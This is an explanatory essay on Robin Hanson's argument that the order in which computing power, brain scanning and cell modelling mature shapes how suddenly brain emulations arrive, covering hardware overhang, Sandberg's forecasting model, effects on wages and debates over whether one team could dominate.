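# Robin Hanson's "Bad Emulation Advance": why the order of brain-emulation technologies matters

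## What did Hanson argue in 2009, and why did he call faster computers bad news?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind on a computer. Engineers would record the structure of one person's brain, then use the recording to build a model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quoted in *Can software suffer?* (2014), describes it as copying the functional structure of a nervous system into software. The economist Robin Hanson calls the resulting mind an "em". In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his later book of the same name, Hanson says someone would have to convince an em that it was the copy, because its latest memories would be those of the human before the scan.

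In 2009 Hanson published a short post, *Bad Emulation Advance*, on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It quotes a news article of 18 November 2009, so it dates from that day or later. Hanson guessed that brain emulations, or ems, would arrive within a century or so and would bring one of the four largest changes of the past hundred million years. IBM had just announced a record brain simulation, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, was paying for a brain-like chip. Hanson agreed that this was big news, but he called it bad news because the parts of the technology might now be ready in the wrong order.

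### The three technologies

An em, or brain emulation, needs computing power, brain scanning and cell modelling. The hardware must be fast and cheap enough to run the emulation. The scan must record a whole brain in enough detail to show where each type of cell sits and what each cell connects to. The cell models must capture how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends out signals. According to Hanson, a good enough scan and models for every type of cell can be combined into an emulation that responds to any input as the original brain would.

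None of these can replace another, as the roundworm *C. elegans* illustrates. It has only about three hundred neurons, and biologists know how they connect. Yet nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system when the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung wrote the book from which Scientific American took *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. There were no good models of the worm's neurons, and the wiring diagram did not show which synapses (the junctions between neurons) excite the next cell and which inhibit it.

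Emulation therefore becomes possible only when the last of the three technologies is ready. If T_C, T_S and T_M are the dates at which computing power, scanning and cell modelling are good enough, the date of the first em is max(T_C, T_S, T_M). Hanson's argument is about which of these dates should be the latest.

### The IBM simulation and the DARPA chip

IBM's simulator, C2, contained 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex. *IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator* (Adee, 2009), which Hanson quotes, reported that the supercomputer took 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of brain activity and drew 1.4 megawatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Modha (2009), who led the IBM team, the machine had 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. That is roughly 14 bytes per synapse. Hanson also quotes Randal Koene, who agreed that the news was big and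 singled out this storage because an earlier large simulation had kept no information for individual synapses.

Vu (2009) wrote in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* that running a human-sized simulation in real time would require a computer about a thousand times as powerful as the fastest supercomputers of the day. Extrapolating from past supercomputers, IBM predicted that such a machine would arrive in 2019. Adee added that IBM expected it to need its own nuclear power plant, even after another decade of progress.

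DARPA funded the work through SyNAPSE, a programme on which it was spending at least $40 million. The goal was a processor that would match a mammal's brain in function, size and power consumption. Adee described the target as a prototype with 10 billion neurons and 1 trillion synapses, drawing no more than a kilowatt and filling less than two litres. Hanson repeats these figures, but the synapse count looks like a slip, because Risk, Simon and Modha give the programme's ultimate aim as 100 trillion synapses, or 10,000 per neuron, the same ratio as in C2.

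Within days Henry Markram, who led the competing Blue Brain project in Lausanne, attacked the announcement in an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. He called the simulation a hoax and a publicity stunt, as Popular Science reported in *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009), and argued that anyone with a large enough machine could have done the same. His technical complaint, which Futurismic quoted in *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009), was that C2 used "point neurons", which represent each cell as a single point with a simple equation. A real neuron has long branches, and channels in its membrane make different parts of the cell behave differently electrically.

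Modha and Markram disagreed less about the facts than the letter suggests. Modha himself described the neurons as having a single compartment, with connections drawn from statistics about mammalian cortex, so no individual cat had supplied the wiring. He also wrote that the simulated cat did not chase the simulated rat, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) relates that he kept correcting journalists, telling them the simulation was cat-scale, not a cat's brain. Markram was a rival with his own project to defend, but the omissions he listed were real. They also undercut a claim in the passage Hanson quoted, where Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, said that each neuron was a faithful reproduction of current knowledge. Adee called the work an "enormous step" for neuroscience in the same article, which Hanson thought was a bit too much. C2 was mainly a feat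 of computing, and Hanson treated it as one.

### Why scan a brain at all?

A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias asked why scanning belongs on the list. The reader argued that anyone with such a detailed model of the human brain could run it from infancy and raise a "baby AI" without copying an existing person.

Hanson uses cell modelling to mean knowledge of how each type of cell works, whereas the objection takes it to mean knowledge of how the whole brain works. Seung illustrates the difference in Scientific American by comparing the brain with electronics. A radio contains only a few types of part, such as resistors and transistors, and what it does depends largely on how they are wired together, so even a perfect model of a transistor is not a design for a radio. The brain likewise has far fewer types of neuron than neurons, so most of the information lies in the wiring. Seung reasons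 that emulations of different people could all share one set of cell models, and only the wiring would be particular to each person.

Simulating a newborn's brain also requires knowing how it is wired. Engineers would still have to scan a newborn, or else simulate the brain's growth from the embryo. Simulating growth requires knowing how genes and early experience form connections, and cell models do not provide this knowledge. Modha conceded that neuroscience had no recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. The shortcuts available in 2009 were poor. C2 used statistical averages. Blue Brain had far more realistic cells but assumed that synapses form at random where nerve fibres touch, a rule to which Seung says researchers had already found exceptions. The activity in both simulations looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than a cat's behaviour, according to Scientific American's *When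 Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, though neither had the senses or muscles needed for behaviour.

If somebody did learn to grow a working brain in software, the reader would be right and scanning would no longer be needed. The infant would still need a body or a simulated world, and an upbringing, whereas a scanned adult would already have an education and a trade. The main obstacle is the missing wiring. Having to raise the infant may be only a small disadvantage, because at a thousand times human speed, twenty years of childhood would pass in about a week if the teachers and surroundings could keep up.

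### Which technology should come last

Hanson preferred the case in which scans and cell models are ready before computers are powerful enough to run them. Hardware improves steadily, so people can anticipate roughly when ems will arrive. The first ems are expensive and can do only the best-paid work, and they take over other jobs slowly as their cost falls. If, for illustration, an em costs $1,000 an hour to run at first and the cost halves every two years, it would match a professional on $250 an hour after four years and a worker on about $31 an hour after ten. Computing is also a large industry with many competing producers, so Hanson saw less danger that only a few people would have the technology.

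Hanson was more doubtful about scanning coming last. Scanning also advances fairly gradually, which should give some warning. One commenter on the post refers to "my review" in the field's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), and so must be Sandberg or Bostrom, who wrote it. He reports that existing methods already showed detail finer than a cell in three dimensions, but only in very small volumes. Outsiders can follow progress in enlarging those volumes. But the scanning industry was small, and Hanson worried that a surprise investment could push it ahead abruptly.

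Scanning is also what economists call lumpy, because it comes in large indivisible units. The first successful scan of a human may take years of work, but each further copy costs only the hardware to run it on. Hanson thought the world might get billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned. Copies of the first few people could hold most of the jobs before many others were scanned. The team that made the first scan might gain great power, unless it had already struck deals with its rivals.

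Hanson least wanted cell modelling to be the last technology to arrive, because progress in it depends on understanding, which can come suddenly. If the computers and scans were already available, a single insight could start the transition to an em economy with almost no notice. He expected this to produce large inequalities of economic and military power, both among the teams racing to succeed and among ordinary people whose work the ems took over.

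This ranking depends on four considerations, which can conflict. Italics in the table mark entries that follow from Hanson's reasoning but that he does not state.

| | Computing power last | Brain scanning last | Cell modelling last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Steady progress | Fairly gradual, but surprise investment could speed it up | A sudden insight could end the wait |
| Competitors | Large industry, many producers | Small industry; the first team may gain much power | Large inequality among teams |
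| Lumpiness | *Each further em needs more hardware* | One scan serves any number of copies | *One set of models serves every scan* |
| Starting cost | High, then falling | *Low if hardware is already cheap* | *Low if hardware is already cheap* |

Having computing power arrive last is the best outcome on every row of the table. The ranking of the other two technologies is less certain. If cell modelling came last, laboratories might already have stored scans of many people, so the first ems could be a varied population instead of copies of one person. Ranking scanning second, as the order of Hanson's list implies, gives more weight to warning than to variety.

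One commenter, who had been estimating a date for each technology separately, supported Hanson on predictability. The commenter thought the hardware date was fairly easy to model from Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing. Scanning might take about a decade once somebody funded it, as with the Human Genome Project, but the commenter had no good way to estimate a date for the neuroscience. The commenter also pointed out that early scans would give neuroscientists new data, so the three dates are not independent.

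Another commenter thought Hanson was being inconsistent, because he had argued elsewhere that one small group was unlikely to leap far ahead of the rest of the world and here seemed to fear exactly that. Hanson replied that local advantage comes in several kinds and degrees, and that most ems could descend from one human without a single power controlling the world. (The reply must be his, because its writer refers to "this post" as his own.) This answer resolves the contradiction, but in giving it Hanson also concedes that the order of the technologies affects how concentrated power becomes.

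### From the ranking to the verdict on DARPA

Hanson wants T_C to be the latest of the three dates. Research that speeds up hardware makes T_C earlier and leaves the others roughly where they were, so it lowers the chance that computing comes last. DARPA's SyNAPSE program seemed to him to be more about special hardware than about cell modelling, and he concluded that the agency was funding "exactly the wrong research". His complaint was about relative speed, so money for cell modelling would have had the opposite effect. If scanning or cell modelling was going to come last anyway, faster hardware would not make the first em arrive sooner. It would only increase the computing power available when the em arrived, which later writers call a hardware overhang.

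Hanson read the programme correctly. The call for proposals, which Modha (2008) excerpts, was for revolutionary advances in "neuromorphic electronic devices", meaning electronics modelled on the nervous system. The project also had a neuroscientific side. IBM offered C2 as a test bed for theories of the brain, and a companion program traced human wiring from magnetic resonance images. But those images show only bundles of fibres, which is far too little detail for an emulation.

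It is harder to say whether the chip would have brought ems closer. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) describes a chip with one million electronic neurons and 256 million synapses that runs on less than a tenth of a watt. Ten thousand such chips would reach the target of 10 billion neurons on about a kilowatt, but with only about a fortieth of the 100 trillion synapses. DARPA mainly had robots and remote sensors in mind and mentioned brain modelling as another possible use. If an em can run on very simple neurons, such hardware makes T_C earlier and Hanson's complaint holds. If it needs neurons as detailed as Markram's, the chip does little for emulation. One commenter on the post first estimated that C2 fell short of a human em in real time by a factor of a hundred thousand, then raised this to ten million or a hundred million if Markram was right. By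 Hanson's ranking, a larger gap would be good news, because it makes computing more likely to come last.

Treating hardware as the safe technology to wait for has another problem. Hanson trusted it because it improves in small steps across a large industry, and $40 million is little money by that industry's standards. But DARPA explicitly excluded small improvements from SyNAPSE. It claimed that ordinary computers were between a million and a billion times less efficient than living systems in complex real-world settings, and it wanted a new kind of machine. A leap of that size would make hardware as hard to predict as cell modelling, and Hanson could no longer rely on a steady fall in costs.

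## How does spare computing power make the arrival more sudden?

If scanning or cell modelling comes last, computers keep getting cheaper during the wait. When the missing technology is ready, the first em needs only a small part of the hardware a laboratory can afford, so the laboratory can run many copies straight away. This spare computing power is called the hardware overhang, though some writers call it a computing overhang.

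### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of computing halves every two years. In year 20, the hardware to run one em at human speed costs a million dollars. Good cell models arrive in year 35, and a way of scanning a whole human brain arrives in year 40. The first em needs all three, so it runs in year 40. By then the price of computing has halved ten times, so a million dollars buys enough hardware for about 1,000 ems (2^10).

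More generally, let T be the date of the first em, T₁ the date at which a million dollars first buys enough hardware for one, and h the time in which the price halves. Then

ems per million dollars on arrival = 2^((T − T₁)/h)

Every two years of further waiting doubles the number of ems that someone can pay to run with a million dollars. If scanning had been ready in year 35, along with the cell models, that number would have been only about 180.

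If prices are the same but the scans and cell models are ready before the computers, a project willing to pay a billion dollars for a single em can buy one in year 0. The price then takes about twenty years to fall to a million dollars, and another twenty to fall to about $1,000, so people have forty years to watch it come down. If scanning comes last instead, an em also costs about $1,000 in year 40, but there are none at any price before then.

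The formula gives a price, but a low price does not guarantee that enough machines exist. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an essay in *Think*, warns that after an overhang AIs could quickly outnumber people and might run thousands or millions of times faster. The overhang in the example is too small for ems to do the same. At $1,000 each, eight billion ems would need about $8 trillion of available hardware. If only $100 billion were available (another invented figure), ems would outnumber people only once $1 million of hardware could run 80,000 of them. At the example's rate of progress, that would require a wait of about 33 years after T₁ instead of 20.

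### The argument began with AI

The argument comes from a debate about AI software. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast by several AI researchers that computing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that cheap hardware would lead to human-level software within about two more decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program a mind.

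Sandberg conceded much to the critics in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the talk he and Carl Shulman had just given. Better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought bigger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. Progress in AI may depend on rare insights that come one after another. If so, extra researchers help little, and 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

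If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI uses nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and further growth must wait for more machines. If software is the limit, hardware becomes more than powerful enough for human-level AI years before the software is ready. When it is, the makers can immediately run many copies, or faster ones. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly smooth transition, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

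He added that the same thing could happen with emulation if researchers got stuck on the neuroscience. For an em, the missing parts would be the scan and the cell models instead of the software.

The wiki on LessWrong, a discussion site, has an entry called *Computing Overhang* that defines an overhang a little differently, as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. A breakthrough in cell modelling could produce both kinds of overhang at once. If the models that arrived last also needed only a thousandth of the expected computing power, a million dollars in the example would run about a million ems.

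Recent progress in AI gives some evidence on whether a new method produces a jump when the computing power for it is already available. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. *The promise of reasoning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, forecast much better results soon because laboratories could still raise their spending on the new kind of training by a few orders of magnitude. Progress did speed up, but without a single leap. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests of capabilities, had since risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. One possible reason there was no leap is that better algorithms also need more computing power for training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that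 efficiency improved by factors in the tens of thousands for developers working at the largest scale, and by far less for small developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme model to show that a leap in algorithms may bring only limited advances until developers have accumulated enough training hardware. An em would need no such training, since its skills come with the scan, so the steady rise of AI is weak evidence that ems would also arrive gradually.

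### Sandberg's model of the arrival date

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) applied the rule of the latest date to 100,000 random scenarios. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how the results vary.

Each scenario begins with a guess at how finely the computer must simulate the brain, which determines how much computing power an em needs. Sandberg centred this guess on detailed electrophysiology, meaning the electrical behaviour of the parts of each cell. He then drew a random budget for the computer between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold step equally likely. For the price of computing, he fitted an S-shaped curve to historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, resampling the data for each scenario so that the curve varied. The hardware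 is ready when the budget covers the computing power the em needs.

He had no comparable trend for the other two technologies. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within the next thirty years and then take about a decade, give or take another decade, like the Human Genome Project. Neuroscience, his name for turning a scan into a working model, starts on the same date but has a standard deviation of thirty years. He doubted that anyone could estimate how long such an open-ended problem would take before learning what kind of problem it was.

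In the model, if emulation ever arrives, there is a 50% chance that it arrives before 2064 and a 2.4% chance that it arrives before 2040. Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of prices that William Nordhaus published in 2001, and with a curve on which prices never stop falling.

| | Koh and Magee prices | Nordhaus prices | Prices fall without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
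| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Generally |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Not given |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Not given |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | None |

Changing the price data moves the median by only five years, but it changes which technology usually comes last. Hanson's preferred order is the most common with the newer data, while the order he liked least is the most common with the older data. The low figures for scanning mostly reflect Sandberg's inputs. Scanning and neuroscience start together, but he gave neuroscience a much wider spread, so it is far more likely to have a long delay.

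Sandberg says that the inputs are "the author's own guesses" and that readers should be very skeptical of the predictions. Even his estimate of computing power per dollar in 2100, which rests on data, has a 90% interval spanning about 37 orders of magnitude. He also left out feedback between scanning and neuroscience, although good scans should speed up neuroscience.

### How large is the overhang in the model?

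Sandberg's measure, which he calls overshoot, is the number of ems one could run for a million dollars when emulation arrives. He chose a million dollars because an em starts to compete with human workers at about that price.

When hardware comes last, overshoot lies between 0.001 and 1 because the first em uses up the whole budget. A billion-dollar project gets a thousandth of an em per million dollars, and a million-dollar project gets one. Hardware comes last in 56% of the main scenarios, and these have no overhang. Sandberg counts only ems that run at human speed, but a slower em needs proportionally less hardware. A team with a million dollars could therefore run a billion-dollar em at a thousandth of human speed, though the em would do less than nine hours' worth of human-speed thinking in a year.

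When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the overshoot varies enormously between scenarios. The densest half of the scenarios has an overshoot below 1,000. But Sandberg also reports a 25% percentile of several billion and a 10% percentile of 10^16. He must be counting from the top, so that a quarter of the scenarios exceed the first figure and a tenth exceed the second. The most extreme cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a breakthrough after decades of falling computing prices. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

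The need for electricity could reduce this effect in practice. In most scenarios an em needs much more power than a biological brain, and in some it needs more than the world's electricity supply. Sandberg's model does not include energy costs, but someone who can afford the processors for a thousand ems may not be able to afford the electricity to run them. Energy costs matter most if ems arrive early. If neuroscience is the last technology to be ready and it arrives late, computers will be so efficient by then that ems need very little power, which adds to the overhang.

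Hanson welcomed the model but objected to how it treats costs. In the earlier version he was commenting on, which used the Nordhaus data, the price of computing approaches a floor by about 2040 and the money available for an emulation project never grows. In many scenarios, ems therefore never become affordable, and brains grown in wombs always remain a cheaper way to produce thoughts than devices made in factories. Hanson could accept physical limits and slower progress, but he found it very implausible that costs would soon stop falling for good while they were still far above those of biological brains, which he thought were themselves far from optimal.

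Without a floor, the median arrival moves half a century later, as the last column of the table shows, because a curve with a constant rate of decline follows the long historical trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Hardware then generally comes last, and the overhang is usually small. Sandberg points out that a steeper curve would meet the hardware requirement sooner and give scanning and neuroscience a larger role again. Hanson's objection is therefore a good one against the scenarios in which ems never arrive, but it leaves the size of the overhang uncertain.

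This version of the model also gives an arrival that is both late and gradual. Sandberg had found that combination hard to defend for AI, but it is easier to defend for ems. A programmer may find a way to write an AI that needs less hardware, whereas the amount of detail an em needs depends on the brain and may be large.

### What the overhang leaves out

Overhang measures the size of the jump. Its formula uses only the date of the first em, so for a given date the overhang is the same whether scanning or cell modelling arrives last. If the cell models in the worked example arrived in year 40 and scanning in year 35, a million dollars would still run about 1,000 ems.

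Hanson's ranking also depends on whether people see the ems coming. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how the order of the technologies affects how much warning people get. He expected that once researchers could automatically emulate small pieces of brain tissue, the rest would mostly be a matter of scale. They could work up from the roundworm through the honeybee, the mouse and the rhesus monkey to a human. If scanning or computing power were the limiting factor, the animal emulations would give people advance notice.

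Hanson thought cell modelling could give far less warning. Researchers might have plenty of scans and fast computers but still produce only a simulation that behaves like a brain having a seizure. Correcting the last fault could then make it work, and even specialists might not know the day before how many faults remained.

If scanning arrives last, spare computing power accumulates, as it does when cell modelling is last, but people also get some warning, as they do when computing is last. In the worked example, researchers have good cell models from year 35, so they could spend five years emulating smaller brains before they scan a human one. People would know that ems were coming, but a million dollars would still be enough to run 1,000 of them on the first day.

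Progress in scanning may also give less warning than Bostrom suggests. A commenter in the reading group recalled that the Human Genome Project spent most of its time improving its technology and sequenced the largest part of the genome in its final year. A brain-scanning project that followed the same pattern would show outsiders little until near the end.

Who gets ems first is a separate question. The same spare computing power could run a thousand copies of one person or a thousand different people, although Hanson worried only about the copies.

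The size of the jump also depends, however, on how long after the others the last technology arrives, which Hanson's post does not discuss. If cell models come last, two years after a million dollars first buys the hardware for an em, that sum will run two ems at the prices in the example. If scanning comes last, thirty years after that date, the same sum will run about 33,000. Hanson liked the order with cell modelling last the least, yet here it gives by far the smaller jump. Someone who cares mainly about the number of ems on the first day would prefer it, though someone who cares mainly about warning might not.

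### Picking the lock

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, gave another reason to expect a jump, even without spare hardware. Technology almost always improves fairly smoothly, she wrote, but emulating a brain would in effect mean copying a finished design instead of building one from scratch. She compared it to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. People might get better at picking locks for years without gaining any of the nanotechnology, and then gain all of it when the lock opens.

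Such a jump could happen whichever technology came last, since a brain simulation that is almost right may be worth very little. Spare hardware determines how many ems people can run once the simulation works. If computing comes last, people can at first run only a single em, which costs a billion dollars.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought the comparison apt but too simple, because there are many intermediate steps between copying a brain and understanding it. As researchers learned more, they could reduce the computing power an em needs, reproduce particular human abilities, or use principles from the brain in other AI, all before a cheap em existed. He guessed that emulation was especially likely to bring a big jump, but he thought the same reasoning made emulation somewhat unlikely, because what people learned from the brain might speed up AI first. The jump would be largest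 if scanning and computing became good enough to copy a brain while people still understood very little about how it worked.

Grace replied that she would expect a jump for many mixes of copying and understanding, as long as copying contributed a large part. She could not think of anything else that people had tried to copy from nature in this way, so the lock comparison can't be checked against earlier cases.

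## What would emulations do to jobs, wages and power when they arrive?

Hanson described a sudden arrival of emulations fifteen years before his blog post. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) called them "uploads" and imagined that researchers would learn to model small units of the brain only after computers had reached human-level power. Once uploads could do useful work, investors would pay to create more of them. He called the day this investment began a "dawn", meaning a sharp transition with dramatic consequences. Because the hardware is ready first, this scenario, which he thought rather likely in 1994, is the kind he warned against in 2009.

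### How copying lowers a wage

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. If somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, the copy would start with all her skills but none of her possessions, so it would have to live on what it earned. She agrees if she expects those earnings to give it a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above what such a life requires, she agrees even if the copy must take out a loan to buy its own hardware.

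An uploaded lawyer can keep copying herself until the extra lawyers have pushed the wage down to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Other uploads' refusal to copy themselves does not protect the wage, because a few willing uploads can supply any number of workers. Hanson concluded that many of the previous lawyers would lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers would rise, and that a large fraction of all lawyers would be copies of one person.

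In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he gave the wage as a sum of three costs:

wage = hardware and running costs + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hardware and electricity for one em cost $10,000 a year, and that training an em as a contract lawyer costs $200,000. If 10,000 copies share the training cost, it adds only $20 per copy, so competition brings the wage down to little more than $10,000 a year. A human lawyer has to recover the whole $200,000 from one career and also pay for food and housing.

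Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. He also thought that people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, so an emulation would gain little from running much faster than its colleagues while they were still human.

### Scarce and plentiful hardware

The same formula applies whichever technology comes last. If computing comes last, wages fall one occupation at a time as hardware gets cheaper, but if hardware is already cheap, an em costs less than almost any human worker from the first day.

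How far wages then fall depends on how many machines there are. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes people making more copies until the rising price of computing meets the falling wage. If lawyers earn $100 an hour and the hardware for an em rents for $2 an hour, enough spare machines for millions of ems would push the wage down towards $2. If there were only enough for a thousand, the wage would hardly move, and employers would bid the rent up towards $100. In that case, the owners of the hardware would take most of the gain until factories had built more.

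Customers could also slow things down. In a 2008 blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson guessed that ems might need months or years to win regulatory approval and find a place in workplaces built for humans.

In a guest post, the economist James Miller described ems arriving while hardware is still expensive. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak time on about $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours, and perhaps run one em at a tenth of human speed. Everyone would expect the price to keep falling, so people would know years in advance that ems were going to remake the economy. But Miller thought governments would spend trillions trying to get there first, and that the American and Chinese militaries might each take risks that both would rather avoid. Hanson replied that there need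 not be a race to win. Still, computing arrives last in Miller's scenario, which is the order Hanson prefers, and Hanson's ranking treats early warning purely as a benefit, even though governments could use those years to race for ems as well as to prepare for them.

### What *The Age of Em* says about the transition

Hanson's 2016 book is mainly about the world after ems have taken over most work. In the *Introduction* he defers the transition, policy and variations on his main scenario to the end of the book. He describes an economy in which trillions of ems may live in a few dense cities, typically running about a thousand times faster than humans. This economy doubles roughly every month, and the era may last only a year or two in human time. In *Variations* he acknowledges that he has mostly described the era as if it were stable. He adds that wages would keep falling with the price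 of computing, since hardware is the main cost of an em's labour.

The order in which the technologies arrive matters little to this settled economy, because competition drives wages down to the cost of hardware in any order. It matters much more during the transition, the subject of the 2009 post, because it affects how suddenly wages fall, who owns the hardware when they fall and whose copies do the work.

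Hanson keeps the 2009 distinctions in the book. In his chapter summaries, he writes that people will anticipate the transition if computers or scans come last, but not if cell models do. He calls the transition "broad" if computers come last and "narrow" in the other two cases, presumably because few people or places would take part at first. He recommends speeding up cell modelling, which fits both the post and the 1994 essay. In the essay, he argued that computers would keep improving while politicians delayed uploading, so a delay would make the transition more sudden and give the earliest uploads a larger advantage. He does not repeat his 2009 complaint about money for hardware in the policies he lists for the book.

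Hanson came to worry less about copies of a few people. In 1994 he thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs if hardware was very cheap, or if scanning was very expensive compared with copying. In 2009 he worried about copies of the very first person. In the book, most ems are copies of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs, about one person in eight million. He expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand humans have been scanned and a thousand useful adjustments to em minds are available.

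A thousand people is still very few, but they win their places by being productive. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to be of younger people who learn better. Someone scanned early could therefore lose out to a better worker. Even so, he writes that the first people scanned and the first cities to host ems would gain an advantage.

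Hanson's chapter summaries don't specify how long the transition would take. The monthly doubling describes economic growth after ems have taken over, so it is a poor guide to the length of the takeover itself.

### Who would gain?

In the em economy humans cannot earn wages and must live on what they own. Hanson expects their total wealth to rise quickly while their share of all wealth falls. In 1994 he argued that most people would come out ahead if they spread their wealth over every kind of capital, including shares in firms that lend to uploads. He also warned that people might not do this and might later demand that politicians fix their mistake. A sudden arrival of emulations makes that mistake more likely because people don't get decades of warning in which to buy shares out of their wages. They have to buy after prices have jumped, when they may already have lost their jobs.

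The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book for Econlib, objected to Hanson's description of humans as marginal. He argued that if humans own most of the assets, they will be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge, as shareholders are today. This is a fair point about humans as a group, but it doesn't apply to a person whose only asset is the ability to work.

Caplan also questioned whether ems would respect human property for long. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing it, the chance in a single human year would be around 40%. That requires about a hundred generations in a year. At the book's typical speed, an em lives a thousand years in one human year, or forty generations of 25 years, which makes the chance about 18% in one human year and 33% over a two-year era. Even a small risk per generation builds up quickly at em speeds, though the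 0.5% is only an illustration and Caplan himself expected people to select ems for docility.

Caplan objected most strongly to Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling. He argued that zoning laws, scarce natural resources and any crucial task that ems did badly would hold growth back, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In a follow-up for Econlib (2016), he wrote that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence such a claim requires. If Caplan is right, ems will spread slowly wherever people still have to build the hardware, but these bottlenecks would not stop anyone from running ems on existing machines. They would therefore slow the transition most if computing were the last technology to arrive, which strengthens Hanson's case for that order.

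Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Slate Star Codex, thought it dangerous to assume, as Hanson often does, that competition will push people towards the best institutions. The predicted fall in wages also depends on competition, since a government or cartel that limited copying could keep wages up. Hanson told io9 that the em economy would then flourish in the few places that allowed it, and that these places would soon dominate the world. This assumes that cautious countries could not stop the permissive ones, and implies that whoever moved first could become very powerful.

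### Could one team take over?

Hanson and Carl Shulman argued about this in the 2008 debate. In a post called "Emulations Go Foom" ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement), Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could copy the winner quickly, and he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. Making ems cheaper would then depend mostly on thousands of small improvements, which would leak to rivals. The leader might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, he did not see how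 one team could take over.

Shulman replied that the leader could put its ems to work on improving ems. Once an em engineer costs less than a human one, the project no longer needs to find experts and is limited only by its hardware. He described the process with three quantities: s is the knowledge the project has built up, in researcher-years, h is its hardware, and e is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

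ds/dt = h × e(s)

where e rises as knowledge improves the software. Suppose that e rises in proportion to s, and that knowledge doubles every year. Ten times as much hardware would make it double about every five weeks. If e rises only with the square root of s, growth loses momentum however much hardware there is. Shulman expected large gains, because human engineers would still be making good progress when ems took over from them. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of easy savings, after which improvements would be hard to find. Neither of them had data on e.

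Hanson's main objection was that a firm's own ems are not really cheap, because a firm that uses an em engineer itself gives up the rent a customer would have paid. Shulman answered that nobody else knows how to make ems until the leader sells some, so research money buys far more for the leader than for anyone else. Selling ems would also risk revealing how to make them.

Hanson's objection works once there is a market in ems, because rivals can then hire the same engineers. Before that, the leader's spare hardware determines how much research it can fit into its head start. A year's lead adds at most one researcher-year if a single em uses up the whole budget, but 100,000 if the project can run 100,000 ems at human speed, although laboratory experiments and chip factories would go no faster. A short lead is therefore much less reassuring if computing is not the last technology to arrive.

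Shulman also thought any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise a leading firm, and could then give it much of the country's computing power. Hanson saw ems as one more technology that displaces competitors by costing less, unlike nuclear weapons, which are good only for war. He accused Shulman of assuming that everyone would behave as if already in a total war. Shulman said peace was not impossible, but would require either treaties with inspections or trust in whoever was ahead.

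### Would copies stay loyal to each other?

Hanson also doubted a takeover because he did not expect early ems to cooperate well enough to hold a strong cartel together, given that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. In his 2010 paper, Shulman proposed that a project could get around this by saving an em in a state tested for loyalty, making copies from that state, and deleting each copy after a short period of work, before its values could drift. He called a group of ems who accept this treatment a superorganism.

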